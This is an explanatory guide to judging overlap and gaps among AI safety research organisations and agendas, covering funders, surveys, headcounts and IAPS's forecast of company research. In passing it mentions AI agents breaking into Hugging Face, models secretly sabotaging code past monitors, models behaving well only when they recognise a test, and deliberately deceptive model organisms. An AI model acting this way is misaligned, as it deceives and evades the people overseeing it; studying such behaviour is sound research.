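# Redundancy and differentiation among AI safety research organisations and agendas

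## What counts as an organisation, an agenda and an overlap

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It includes work on preventing people from misusing a system and on alignment, the problem of getting a system to act as its makers and users intend. Work is redundant when it produces what other groups already supply, and differentiated when it adds something they do not. Anyone who founds, funds or joins a research group has to judge whether its work will be redundant or differentiated, usually from websites, papers and conversation, although many groups describe themselves in the same few words.

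### Who does the research and who pays for it

Five kinds of people and institutions do AI safety research. AI companies such as Anthropic employ safety teams. Nonprofits work outside the companies and sometimes examine them. Redwood Research, for example, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Universities have groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Governments run institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Independent researchers have no permanent employer in the field and live on grants or fellowships, though it is not always clear who counts as independent. *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a programme in which OpenAI pays fellows a stipend and supplies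 computing power and mentors, a nonprofit called Constellation provides desks in Berkeley, and the fellows get no access to OpenAI's internal systems.

Companies pay for their own teams. Philanthropy funds much of the other work, and Coefficient Giving is the dominant grantmaker. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a platform for public grant proposals, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $409 million in 2025 and forecasts about $1 billion for 2026. Manifund calls many of its numbers best guesses, but the 2025 figure is larger than all its other entries for that year combined. Individual donors also matter. Jaan Tallinn is paying about $34 million of the 2026 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Two US government agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offer university teams about $1.5 million for a year's work on subjects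 that include interpretability and control.

Research funding often comes from several kinds of funder at once. AISI's Alignment Project has £27 million for some 60 research projects, and Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists public agencies, philanthropies and AI companies among its backers. OpenAI, whose share is $7.5 million, said that its money would not influence which projects AISI selects, and that outside teams could explore ideas that fit no single organisation's roadmap, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. A funder's name is therefore a poor guide to the content of the work. Different funders may also be exposed to the same financial risk. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a main funder of Coefficient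 Giving, both have much of their wealth tied to AI, so a crash in AI companies' value could shrink several budgets at once.

### Research agendas

A research agenda is a set of projects that share a problem, a method or a group of people. The definition has to be loose because agendas are loose groupings. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, an annual survey of the field, groups work by similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators", according to its *Methodology*. Some of its agendas have a clear centre, such as Anthropic's work on circuits, the small mechanisms inside a neural network. Others have no leader, and the people working on them hardly see them as agendas.

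Interpretability, a large family of such agendas, is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and produces its answer from the last of them. Interpretability researchers try to find out what the intermediate numbers stand for. One ambition, called mechanistic interpretability, is to reverse-engineer the whole network. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes a more modest agenda, which applies light tools to particular safety problems. One such tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads one property off the internal numbers, such as whether the model is pursuing a hidden goal. Another is a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to the model's own to shift its behaviour. The agenda's theory of change, or stated chain of steps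 from a research result to lower risk, is that such tools quickly become monitors and controls for real systems.

Pragmatic interpretability shows that agendas and organisations do not match one to one. The survey's editors link it to Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, among others. The agenda therefore spans two rival companies and a university, and Anthropic also pursues the circuits work and other agendas. Organisations also merge. Timaeus, an interpretability group, started in 2023 with $143,000 received through Manifund. It later joined Resolution, an organisation to which Coefficient Giving has given $160 million, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). The merger reduced the number of organisations by one, but that count does not show whether the research stopped.

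Evaluation is the other family that recurs throughout the field. An evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or what it tends to do when given the choice, and the word covers very different work. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) has separate entries for general capability tests (34 papers), for autonomy, meaning whether a system can carry out long tasks alone (13), for a model's awareness of itself and its situation (11), and for knowledge useful in biological or chemical weapons (6). The review acknowledges that capability testers mostly draw a few samples from an enormous space of possible behaviour, so a second group could find much that the first one missed.

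People draw the boundaries between agendas differently. The survey's editors first divided the field into "control" and "understanding", then a year later into "black-box" work, which treats the model as sealed, and "white-box" work, which looks inside it. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)*, by a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI, instead groups work by subject, such as how to teach a model human values and how to supervise a model whose output people cannot check. These choices can greatly change a count. *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the United States Congress, gives an example from science education. GAO's review found 209 programmes at 13 agencies, while a White House committee, using a different definition of "programme" and figures from the following fiscal year,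 found 252 at 11.

### Four kinds of overlap

GAO defines programmes as overlapping when they have similar goals, use similar activities or strategies, or serve similar beneficiaries. It defines them as duplicative when they carry out the same activities or provide the same services to the same beneficiaries. Overlap can be an early sign of duplication, though GAO adds that several bodies in one area may be appropriate when the task is large or complex. These definitions also work for research if results are counted separately from methods, because two groups can run an identical procedure on different models and learn different things. Two research groups can therefore overlap in four ways, by sharing a problem, a method, a result or a user.

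A shared problem is the most common kind of overlap and the weakest evidence of waste. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) places 24 agendas under the difficulty of specifying human values. These placements are the editors' guesses about which problem each agenda would help with if it succeeded, and agendas with the same target may have nothing else in common. Two groups share a method if, for example, both train probes, even if one looks for hidden goals and the other for medical knowledge. They share a result if they would establish the same fact or build the same tool, even by different methods. They share a user if the same people would act on their work, such as a company's release team, a regulator or other researchers. Shared users are the hardest overlap to establish from documents. When papers do not show whether two programmes reach the same individuals,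 GAO advises its analysts to go through case files or interview administrators and beneficiaries. For research, the equivalent is to interview the people who would use the result.

An invented case shows how little a label settles. Alder and Birch are two small groups, and both call themselves evaluation organisations.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A model may help an amateur to make a dangerous pathogen | A model may behave well only when it recognises a test |
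| Method | Volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model | Analysts compare the model's conduct in obvious and in disguised tests |
| Result | The rise in the volunteers' success rate | The amount by which test scores overstate good conduct |
| User | A company that must decide on a release | Academics who design tests |

The rows have nothing in common, so a funder who turned Birch away because "Alder already does evaluations" would be misled by a shared label. Another organisation, Cedar, calls itself a biosecurity group but duplicates Alder's work. Unaware of Alder, it recruits its own volunteers and delivers the same figure about the same model to the same company.

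Real groups are seldom so easy to tell apart. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a new nonprofit whose website explains how it differs from other safety work. It wants precise definitions of safety and mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before deployment, as in cryptography. It presents this as a complement to evaluation, interpretability, alignment training and control. On that account, it works on the same broad problem as all of them and differs in method and result. But those are the kinds of work that resemble it least, so finding out whether RESI duplicates anyone would mean comparing it with other groups that seek formal guarantees.

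### The basic terms

Coverage is how far existing work, published or not, addresses a stated problem. The problem must be specific for coverage to be measured. One can find out whether anybody has tested if a given model raises an amateur's success rate, but nobody can measure coverage of "biosecurity". Duplication is work by two groups that would yield the same result for the same users. Replication is deliberately repeating a study to check whether its result holds. If Cedar had read Alder's report, doubted the figure and run the trial again for that reason, the same laboratory work would have been replication.

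A gap is a problem that matters, that people can work on, and that gets too little work. A question that nobody studies is not a gap if the answer would be useless. Neglectedness is how few people and how little money a problem receives. Tractability is how much progress a given addition of people or money would produce. A neglected problem may also be hard to make progress on. The survey lists only 6 agendas under corrigibility, the property of a system that accepts correction and shutdown, compared with 24 for specifying values. That may be because corrigibility is neglected, or because researchers looked at the problem and could not see how to begin. The number of agendas also doesn't show how many people or how much money a problem receives.

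Marginal value is what one more researcher, grant or organisation adds to what would exist anyway, and it can be low even for an excellent group. In a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, a reader objected that he could name five organisations able to absorb another $10 million. Coefficient Giving replied that a group may perform well and still have uses for more money that fall below the funder's bar "on the current margin", but it also acknowledged a queue of grantees that it lacked the staff to investigate. A proposal may therefore go unfunded because it is weak or because nobody has investigated it yet.

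The counterfactual is what would happen if the proposed work were not done. For example, according to the same post, when a strong candidate declines a grantmaking job, the position usually stays empty rather than going to the second-best candidate, and the money often waits another year. The writer is recruiting and so has reason to put this strongly, but the argument correctly compares the hire with what would happen without one.

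Displacement is the loss to other safety work when a new group draws people or money away from it. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) praised researchers who take on ambitious problems. A commenter who signs as Buck replied that mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field overall, because of what the people who worked on it could have done instead. Buck gave no estimate of what that would have been, so the claim is hard to assess. Claims of displacement usually have this problem because the lost work leaves no papers.

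### Two ways to be wrong

A person who judges overlap badly may do redundant work, or may leave needed work undone because someone seems to be doing it.

Redundant work uses up salaries, computing and years of skilled people's time that could have gone to other work. It happens easily because much research is not public. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety uses only public information and, by its own account, mostly captures the kind of work that already fits into a paper. A founder who trusts such a list can spend two years on something that a company finished but never released. The duplicate work may still have some value if someone can compare the two results and they agree.

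The opposite error is to assume that work is being done when it isn't, which loses the protection that work would have given. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from March 2023, describes how this happens. So many people talk about the problem that, from a distance, many seem to be working on it, but up close the writer found far fewer who were. The essay is out of date on numbers, since the survey's editors believe the field grows by around 20% a year. But the error is probably no less likely now, because more groups and more money make it easier to assume that somebody is already doing the work.

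Which error is worse depends on the problem and on how soon people would notice the mistake. They usually notice redundant work when the second paper appears. They may not notice a neglected problem until a system fails, and until then each group can believe that another is working on it. Too much fear of duplication drives people away from any subject with a crowded label, as happened with Birch, while too little leads to cases like Cedars.

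The steps are in this order because later ones depend on earlier ones. The first is to search for people already working on the stated problem, including those who do not publish. The second is to forecast what they and others will do without the proposal. Where the new work would overlap with theirs, the next step is to decide whether a second group would waste effort or provide a useful check. Any apparent gap that remains needs testing, because there may be a good reason nobody is working on it. If the gap is real, the next step is to estimate what the new agenda would add after displacement. It makes sense to choose between founding an organisation and joining an existing one only after making that estimate.

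## Finding out who already does the work

A search for existing work begins with a precise description of the proposal, which determines what counts as similar. The searcher then checks surveys, lists, papers and grant pages, asks the groups found there what they are doing now, and records the answers in a grid beside the proposal. A few days may be enough for a single project, but founding an organisation justifies several weeks.

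### Describing the proposal

A description of a group's work that can be compared with others has seven parts: the problem, the threat behind it, the method, the models and access needed, the output, the user, and the date of the first result. Groups can overlap in four of these: problem, method, output and user. The other three show differences that a short description would leave out. A team that can use a model only through a public chat window cannot repeat an experiment that reads the model's internal numbers. A result that arrives after a company has released its model cannot inform the decision to release it.

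The threat needs its own line because one label can cover conflicting aims. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three things that researchers mean by "AI alignment": that a system reliably does the tasks people give it, that systems in use do not create or worsen harmful social trends, and that a future system does not pursue its own goals against human interests. The paper's example of a conflict is hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods. Reducing it makes a model more reliable and may limit misinformation, but alignment researchers who fear a takeover may object unless other precautions come with it, because it also makes the model more competent.

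The description should also be narrow enough for a stranger to say "no, we don't do that". Suppose an invented group, Hazel, wants to study monitoring. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. A monitor is a second model that reads the text for signs of bad intent. If Hazel wrote "We study chain-of-thought monitoring", the description would match dozens of people. Hazel could instead write "We will measure how often a monitor misses deliberate sabotage in programming tasks that take a skilled person more than eight hours". Very few people would match that, and each of them could say exactly how their work differs.

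### Field surveys

The best place to start for technical work is the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, which the research group Arb Research produces with funding from Coefficient Giving. For the 2025 edition, the editors collected more than 3,000 links, though the survey's methodology page also gives figures of "2000+" and 3,300. The links came from preprints with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, posts on the web forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, other people's reading lists and a year of Twitter. A language model then removed links that looked irrelevant and assigned the rest to agendas. The editors found that this step systematically left things out, so they set the filter cautiously and manually reviewed everything that passed. They kept 700 to 800 links, sorted into about 70 agendas. Ten friends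 read the draft, and the editors asked 50 researchers to quickly check the parts they knew best.

Many entries in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) include the information a searcher needs: a theory of change, some researchers' names, published criticism, funders, outputs and a guess at the number of people. The entry on chain-of-thought monitoring, where Hazel would begin, lists 17 outputs and more than a dozen names. The editors warn that they are not specialists in most of these subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry, so after a day's reading Hazel's founders will probably know more about their own subject than they could learn from the survey.

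A subject is often absent from the survey because of the survey's scope or search method. The editors leave out misuse, policy, AI rights, standards, secure data centres and automated cybersecurity, among other things. Alder's trial of whether a model helps amateurs to make a pathogen is misuse research, so it might not appear, even though the survey has an entry for tests of weapons knowledge. The survey can also miss a relevant preprint if the preprint uses none of the three search phrases and its author is not among the 120. The editors say that omitting a paper or a researcher "is not strong negative evidence about their relevance".

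The survey is also ageing. It covers the year to 30 November 2025, and no 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early October 2026. One co-author, who signs as technicalities, wrote in a comment that the team was thinking of updating it continuously instead of yearly. Two newer documents partly fill the gap. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July, arranges the field by the kind of work needed, with separate headings for assessing the risk of losing control of a system and for the secure infrastructure that evaluations require. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a literature review from February, covers the stages of risk management from planning to mitigation and names the actors best placed to solve each open problem. Both help with vocabulary and with deciding whom to ask.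 But they list priorities and well-placed actors without showing whether anyone has started, so a searcher who treats them as maps of current work may assume that someone is working on a problem when nobody is.

### Organisation lists and headcounts

Surveys of agendas should be checked against lists of organisations, because a group may work on several agendas or on one that the survey's editors did not recognise. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) has the longest recent list with staff numbers. McAleese found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites. He estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each organisation from its team page, LinkedIn and published work, with one FTE equal to the work of one full-time employee. He calls the final figure "an intuitive guess".

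The totals were 629 FTEs at 70 technical organisations and 500 FTEs at 49 non-technical organisations, which do work such as policy research and advocacy. Of the technical organisations, 67 were still active, with 604 FTEs. The common statement that about 600 people work on technical AI safety and 500 on the rest comes from these figures. They changed once, after a reader noticed that Apart Research appeared twice in the technical list, with 10 people and with 40, and McAleese removed the duplicate. The tables under the post still show the older totals of 645 and 489.

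Other readers corrected individual entries, some upwards and some downwards. A researcher at CHAI counted about 18 technical FTEs there where the list had 10, and another reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people where the list had 30. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which was listed with 25, said that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks of very advanced AI. One reader noticed that each new count had raised the numbers for past years, and took this to suggest that McAleese kept discovering people who had been there all along and that the true current figure was 50 to 100% higher. McAleese replied that he had also changed his model. He used to assume that an organisation began with one person and grew steadily, and he now assumes that it has had today's staff since it was founded. That explains part of the rise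 in past years, but it doesn't show that today's list is complete. If the reader is right, the technical total is somewhere between 900 and 1,200.

Definitions affect the total even more than missing names do. Arb Research puts the number of FTEs in one agenda, "iterative alignment", at more than 500 "in some sense". This work adjusts a model's behaviour by further training, and the teams that prepare commercial models for release do most of it. McAleese's figures for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta add up to 90. He included teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, so he probably left out most of the engineers who train commercial models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who quotes either total is taking a position, perhaps without noticing, on whether those engineers do safety research. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts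 Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a newspaper column, suggests that the people who focus on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people at most, based on a rough estimate of safety staff at the companies.

Adding up the survey's agendas does not give a better total either, because the same people appear in several. This problem also came up with McAleese's earlier count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, when a commenter went through leading authors on the Alignment Forum and found that four or five already belonged to organisations on the list. A check of every author over about six months then produced a separate estimate of some 80 people. The survey's guesses for single agendas are also too wide to show whether an agenda is neglected. They run from 5 to 50 FTEs for control, which looks for ways to get useful work safely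 from a model that may be hostile, and from 10 to 100 for chain-of-thought monitoring.

The list is therefore more useful to a searcher as a directory than as a count, but its categories can mislead because McAleese gives each organisation only one. He lists Anthropic under interpretability, but Arb Research names 13 safety-related teams at the company, including teams for control, evaluations and the character of its models. Hazel's founders would find nothing about monitoring under Anthropic's category, so they would need to look further.

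### Papers, posts and grant pages

After the surveys and lists, the searcher should pick the two or three papers closest to the proposal and check both the papers they cite and the papers that cite them. This finds work on the same problem that uses different terms, because authors often cite work they would never have thought to search for. The Shallow Review's editors also used Google Scholar's "cited by" lists and forum backlinks to find criticism, and still thought they had missed much of it. Criticism is worth looking for because a good objection to an agenda may explain why a group gave it up.

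Companies also publish safety work outside papers. Arb Research notes that OpenAI's system cards, the reports that accompany its new models, run to about 60 pages and now contain a large part of its public safety work. A search limited to papers would miss this work, as would any count of company papers, such as the one by the policy institute IAPS. Forum posts matter too, because small groups often post a plan or a negative result that they never turn into a paper.

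Grant pages can show work before there are any results. Manifund publishes proposals with the applicant's plan and budget, so a searcher can find a project in the month it starts. Funders' requests for proposals, by contrast, describe work that funders would like to pay for. If a request contains Hazel's exact question, that suggests demand for the work, but other applicants have probably read the request too.

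### Asking the groups

Documents describe work that was finished or planned some months ago, so finding out what a group is doing now requires asking it. The Shallow Review's editors contacted people from most of the agendas that had no public output during the year, to check for missed work. They listed the active agendas among these separately and moved the inactive ones to a section called the Graveyard.

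A short message to each group doing closely related work should include the one-paragraph description and ask what the group is working on, what it has finished without publishing, and what it has dropped and why. The last answer is often the most valuable and the hardest to find in print. Most groups drop a project without publishing their reasons, so the next team to have the same idea can't learn from them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team was an exception when it published its disappointing results with one popular tool and announced that it was giving the tool lower priority.

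Some groups will not answer fully. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), a nonprofit that works on preventing suffering on a vast scale, writes in its annual review that much of its research on when and how to intervene "remains non-public". Company staff may have signed agreements that prevent them from describing a project. They may still be able to answer a question such as "If we gave you this number next summer, would you learn anything from it?" A "no" is strong evidence that the work would duplicate what that user already knows, and it reveals little about the company's own work. Not getting a reply is very weak evidence, since busy people ignore most of their mail.

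### The comparison grid

The grid has one column for the proposal and one for each close neighbour. Hazel and the three other groups in the sample below are invented.

| | Hazel (proposal) | Elm (university) | Fir (company team) | Gorse (nonprofit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Monitors may miss sabotage in long programming tasks | Monitors may miss sabotage in short tasks | Same as Hazel | Same as Hazel |
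| Threat | A model secretly plants flaws in its developer's software | Same | Same | Outside attackers misuse the model |
| Method | Tell a model to sabotage its task; count what the monitor catches | Same | Same | Same, with people checking every transcript |
| Models and access | Two models that anyone can download | One such model | Its own unreleased model | Public chat service |
| Output | Miss rate by length of task | One overall miss rate | Miss rate by length of task | None |
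| User | Any company that relies on monitors | Other researchers | Its own release team | Regulators |
| Date | June 2027 | Paper, March 2026 | Under way | Stopped in 2025 |
| Evidence | Own plan | Paper; email, September 2026 | Conversation, September 2026 | Survey entry; call, October 2026 |
| What Hazel would add | – | Long tasks | A figure that outsiders can see | A finished study |

All four groups would appear under "chain-of-thought monitoring", but the grid shows three different relations to the proposal. Elm shares Hazel's method but not its result, so Hazel might save some months by borrowing Elm's software. Fir is producing almost the same result for its own release team, which will not share it, so Hazel's work would be redundant for that team but new to other companies. Gorse produced nothing, but its entry may be the most useful in the grid. It stopped because reading long transcripts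 cost more than it could afford, and Hazel's budget has no line for that.

Every cell in the grid needs a source and a date, because "Fir is working on this" could come from someone at Fir last week or from a two-year-old survey. A cell that nobody can fill should stay empty, so that readers know to ask the group. A method or user guessed from the group's title or mission statement could be mistaken for a confirmed answer. If the last row is hard to write for some neighbour, either the proposal is still too vague or the two projects are the same.

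### How a search goes wrong

Different communities often use different names for similar work. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, compare AI safety with AI ethics, which deals more with bias, fairness and present harms. Ethics researchers write about "transparency" where safety researchers write about "interpretability", and both terms concern models whose workings people cannot see. "Accountability" in ethics and "scalable oversight" in safety both concern how people can supervise complex systems. Someone who searches using only one community's terms may conclude that nobody has worked on a problem that the other community has studied for years.

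In the same paper, Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate the two communities are. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified each paper as safety, ethics or mixed according to its keywords. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two communities.

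Some of the study's other results make the divide look smaller. When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains, so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than from the divide. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, which is below the 21.5% expected by chance but above the 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers. About half the authors with two or more papers had keywords from both sides. The study also leaves out preprints, where much safety work first appears. It is good evidence that the two communities mostly write papers separately, but it doesn't show that they are unaware of each other's results, since people can read work by authors they have never written with. For a searcher, it is worth repeating the search in the other community's vocabulary and asking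 one person who publishes there.

Roytburg and Miller also tested how well their keywords worked, which few searchers do. On 225 papers that they had labelled by hand, the safety keywords caught about 91% of safety papers and the ethics keywords 80% of ethics papers, with false-alarm rates of 41% and 56%. These results probably overstate how well the keywords work, because the safety and ethics papers in the test came from the same surveys as the keywords. Even a good list of terms is likely to miss more than one relevant paper in ten and return many irrelevant ones.

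Language models can help filter out irrelevant papers, but they add errors of their own. In Roytburg and Miller's check of 120 decisions about whether a paper belonged, the model agreed with each of two human readers more than 90% of the time. These systems seem suited to sorting papers that somebody has already found, but using them to find and describe work is riskier. A reader from AE Studio reported that the company's entry in the 2025 Shallow Review listed three outputs with correct links but nonexistent titles, and a criticism of its work with an invented title and a placeholder URL. The reader suspected that a language model had produced the errors. In answer to a separate question about AI assistance, a member of the review team wrote that people had written the whole review, and pointed to its notes on how they had used language models. One use was to extract metadata, the descriptive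 details of each link.

The AE Studio entry may not be the only one with this fault. In Arb Research's survey, one entry names Nevan Wichers as first author of a paper on "inoculation prompting", a way of limiting bad behaviour by asking for a mild form of it in training, and another names Said Boulite. The second entry also credits a paper on "unsupervised elicitation" to Haotian Jiang, while elsewhere the survey credits it to Jiaxin Wen. Whatever the cause, a searcher who relied on these entries could write to the wrong people. Newer language models may make fewer such mistakes, but a searcher can guard against them with little effort by opening every link and copying the title and authors from the work itself.

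Lists also include groups that have closed and omit some that are still active. McAleese's technical table still includes the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and gives 2024 as the year both closed. MIRI ended only its technical research, and the non-technical table lists it as an advocacy group. The technical table also lists Timaeus separately, although it has since joined Resolution. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) omitted a researcher who was still working on what the survey called "social-instinct AGI", an approach that draws on human social instincts. He had been in the 2023 edition, and the editors restored the section after he commented. Following people is often more reliable than following organisations. Sam Bowman's alignment group at New York University closed in 2024, and the 2025 survey lists him as the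 leader of a team on alignment evaluations at Anthropic.

MIRI's name can also mislead. Anyone who relied on the words "research institute" would assume that its technical work continues, and might leave a problem to an organisation that no longer works on it. Nothing in the Center on Long-Term Risk's name suggests research on the personalities that language models adopt, but that is the subject of its experimental work for 2026. A forum writer made a similar point about CSET, a policy centre concerned with security and emerging technology. Someone with an idea for regulating medical AI might drop it because CSET exists, although the writer thinks people at CSET would be surprised to hear that anyone considered medical regulation their job. This kind of mistake lasts because nobody has a reason to correct it and organisations rarely announce what they don't cover, so the searcher has to ask.

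### When to stop

A search can't prove that nobody else is doing the work, but it can reach a point where more searching is unlikely to change the decision. The simplest sign of this is that new sources keep turning up groups already in the grid.

A rough calculation that ecologists use to estimate animal populations can support that impression. It requires two separate searches, such as one through surveys and one through grant pages. If the first finds *a* groups, the second finds *b*, and *m* groups appear in both, the estimated total is *a* × *b* ÷ *m*. Suppose the surveys yield 12 groups close to Hazel's and the grant pages yield 10, with 8 in common. The second search found 8 of the first search's 12, or two thirds, so its 10 groups are probably about two thirds of the total, which would be about 15. The two searches together found 14, so about one is still missing.

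The method assumes that being in one source does not make a group more likely to be in the other. That is false here, because groups that publish and seek attention tend to appear in every source, while a company team may appear in none. The estimate is therefore usually too low, and it gives almost no information about secret work. Hazel can learn about such work only through conversations, so it should not stop until it has spoken to someone who works, or recently worked, at each company likely to have a team like Fir.

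How much enquiry is worthwhile depends on the size of the project. If Hazel's project would take one person two months, a fortnight of enquiries is too much, and publishing the plan on a forum with a request for objections may work better. If it would commit several people for years, the founders should keep going until every close neighbour has answered or ignored a reminder, and until they can say what findings in the grid's remaining empty cells would change the plan. They should then date the grid and check it again before the first hire.

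## Predicting whether others will do the work anyway

A comparison grid shows the field as it was when somebody filled it in, but a new project competes with whatever exists when its own results come out. Hazel, the invented monitoring group, drew up its grid in October 2026 and plans to report its miss rates in June 2027. Its founders need to forecast whether anyone else will have given the same users the same figures by then.

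The forecast has to estimate separately whether others will finish the work and whether they will share it. Fir, the company team in Hazel's grid, will probably finish its measurement, but finishing alone would not help the other companies Hazel wants to serve.

### What companies had published by 2024

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) tried to predict which safety research the leading AI companies would leave to others. They first counted the papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024 on building systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm. To find these papers, they searched the companies' websites and looked for preprints with safety terms in the title and a first author from one of the three companies. They then assigned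 each paper to the best-fitting of eleven categories.

The first version, from September 2024, had 61 papers. A coding error had left out 19, and the corrected version has 80. Ten of the missing papers were about human feedback, and two were about unlearning, a category that had appeared empty. IAPS still gave the old total on its website a year later. The table uses the corrected counts, with rounded shares.

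| Approach | Papers | Share | What IAPS expected of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback: training models on people's judgements of their answers | 31 | 39% | No large fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | No large fall |
| Robustness: acceptable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | No large fall |
| Power-seeking: measuring and reducing a system's tendency to gather power | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
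| Honest AI: getting systems to report what they believe | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| Safety by design: new kinds of AI that would be safer from the start | 2 | 3% | Little change |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% | Some growth |
| Model organisms of misalignment: models that researchers deliberately build to misbehave, so as to study them | 1 | 1% | Little change |
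| Multi-agent safety: risks that arise when AI systems interact | 0 | 0% | Little change |
| Control | 0 | 0% | Some growth |

Even the corrected count is incomplete. In comments on *IAPS*, a forum post by Stein-Perlman (2024), Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind wrote that the data missed about half of his company's mechanistic interpretability output. He listed three missing papers, two more that would qualify under a broad definition, and two blog posts he considered as substantial as Anthropic posts on the list. Delaney replied that most of the papers lacked the right words in their titles and weren't linked on the company's website, and that for the posts he had accepted each company's own view of what counts as a paper. The totals therefore depend partly on how companies label and present their work.

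Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, thought counting papers was a poor strategy altogether. He also thought research outside the companies had probably produced more safety progress than research inside them. If so, a forecast for three companies covers less than half of the likely competition.

### What companies have reason to do

Because companies don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also considered three incentives for companies to do each kind of research. Research can improve a company's reputation with customers and recruits, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful.

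Training on human feedback makes chatbots more helpful, prevents embarrassing answers and helps to keep them within rules on matters such as hate speech. But Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour techniques that were ready to use over speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. So a category with 31 papers can still contain a neglected agenda.

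Companies have reasons to avoid building model organisms, such as deliberately deceptive models. Doing so may alarm the public and give legislators evidence for new rules. It also shows that the company knew of a danger, which could count against it in a negligence case. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post objected that the effect on legislation depends on the result, since a failure to produce such models would suggest that alignment is easier and regulation less necessary. Companies also have less reason to work on multi-agent safety, because it may be unclear whom to blame when several companies' systems interact and cause harm. Safety by design would produce results too late to suit most business plans.

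Companies' strong incentives to do safety research don't make outside work redundant. Companies want evaluations that show their systems to be safe, which also gives them a reason to make the tests easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues thought that governments and philanthropists might usefully support evaluation research however much the companies did. In robustness, they suspected that companies were doing more than the papers showed, because publishing a defence can help attackers defeat it. Hazel's subject is similar, because a company that relies on monitors needs to know how often they fail but has little reason to publish that information.

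The analysis leaves out the values of a company's founders and staff, which is a serious omission. Anthropic wrote 12 of the 17 interpretability papers in the first count, and Delaney and colleagues wondered whether this reflected the company's values and history more than general incentives. A forecaster should therefore find out who inside a company wants the work done and whether they still work there.

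### How the forecast has aged

IAPS expected companies to gain little new reason to work on model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design. It concluded that progress in these areas might be slow without help from governments, philanthropists, civil society or universities. The forecast gave no number of papers and no date, so it is hard to prove wrong. The 2024 shares are now out of date, and judging the forecast more than partially would require repeating the original search for all three companies from August 2024 onwards.

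The forecast looks doubtful for multi-agent safety. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported on the company's *Alignment Science Blog* that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. This is one study rather than a sustained programme, but IAPS had found no paper in this category from any of the three companies. There were signs of change in 2024, when Delaney and colleagues pointed out that companies were building more autonomous systems, which would have to interact safely. They also knew that Google DeepMind had done relevant work outside their search, including Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among agents.

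Public funders have supported work on safety by design, as IAPS thought might be necessary. ARIA, a British government research agency, had already put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists experts in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check systems, among the programme's teams. AISI has since funded Scientist AI, a system that the nonprofit LawZero is designing to be safe from the start. Anthropic and OpenAI both contribute to the fund that pays for it, so company money can reach a subject on which the companies publish little. The recount would need to check whether their own research on the subject has grown.

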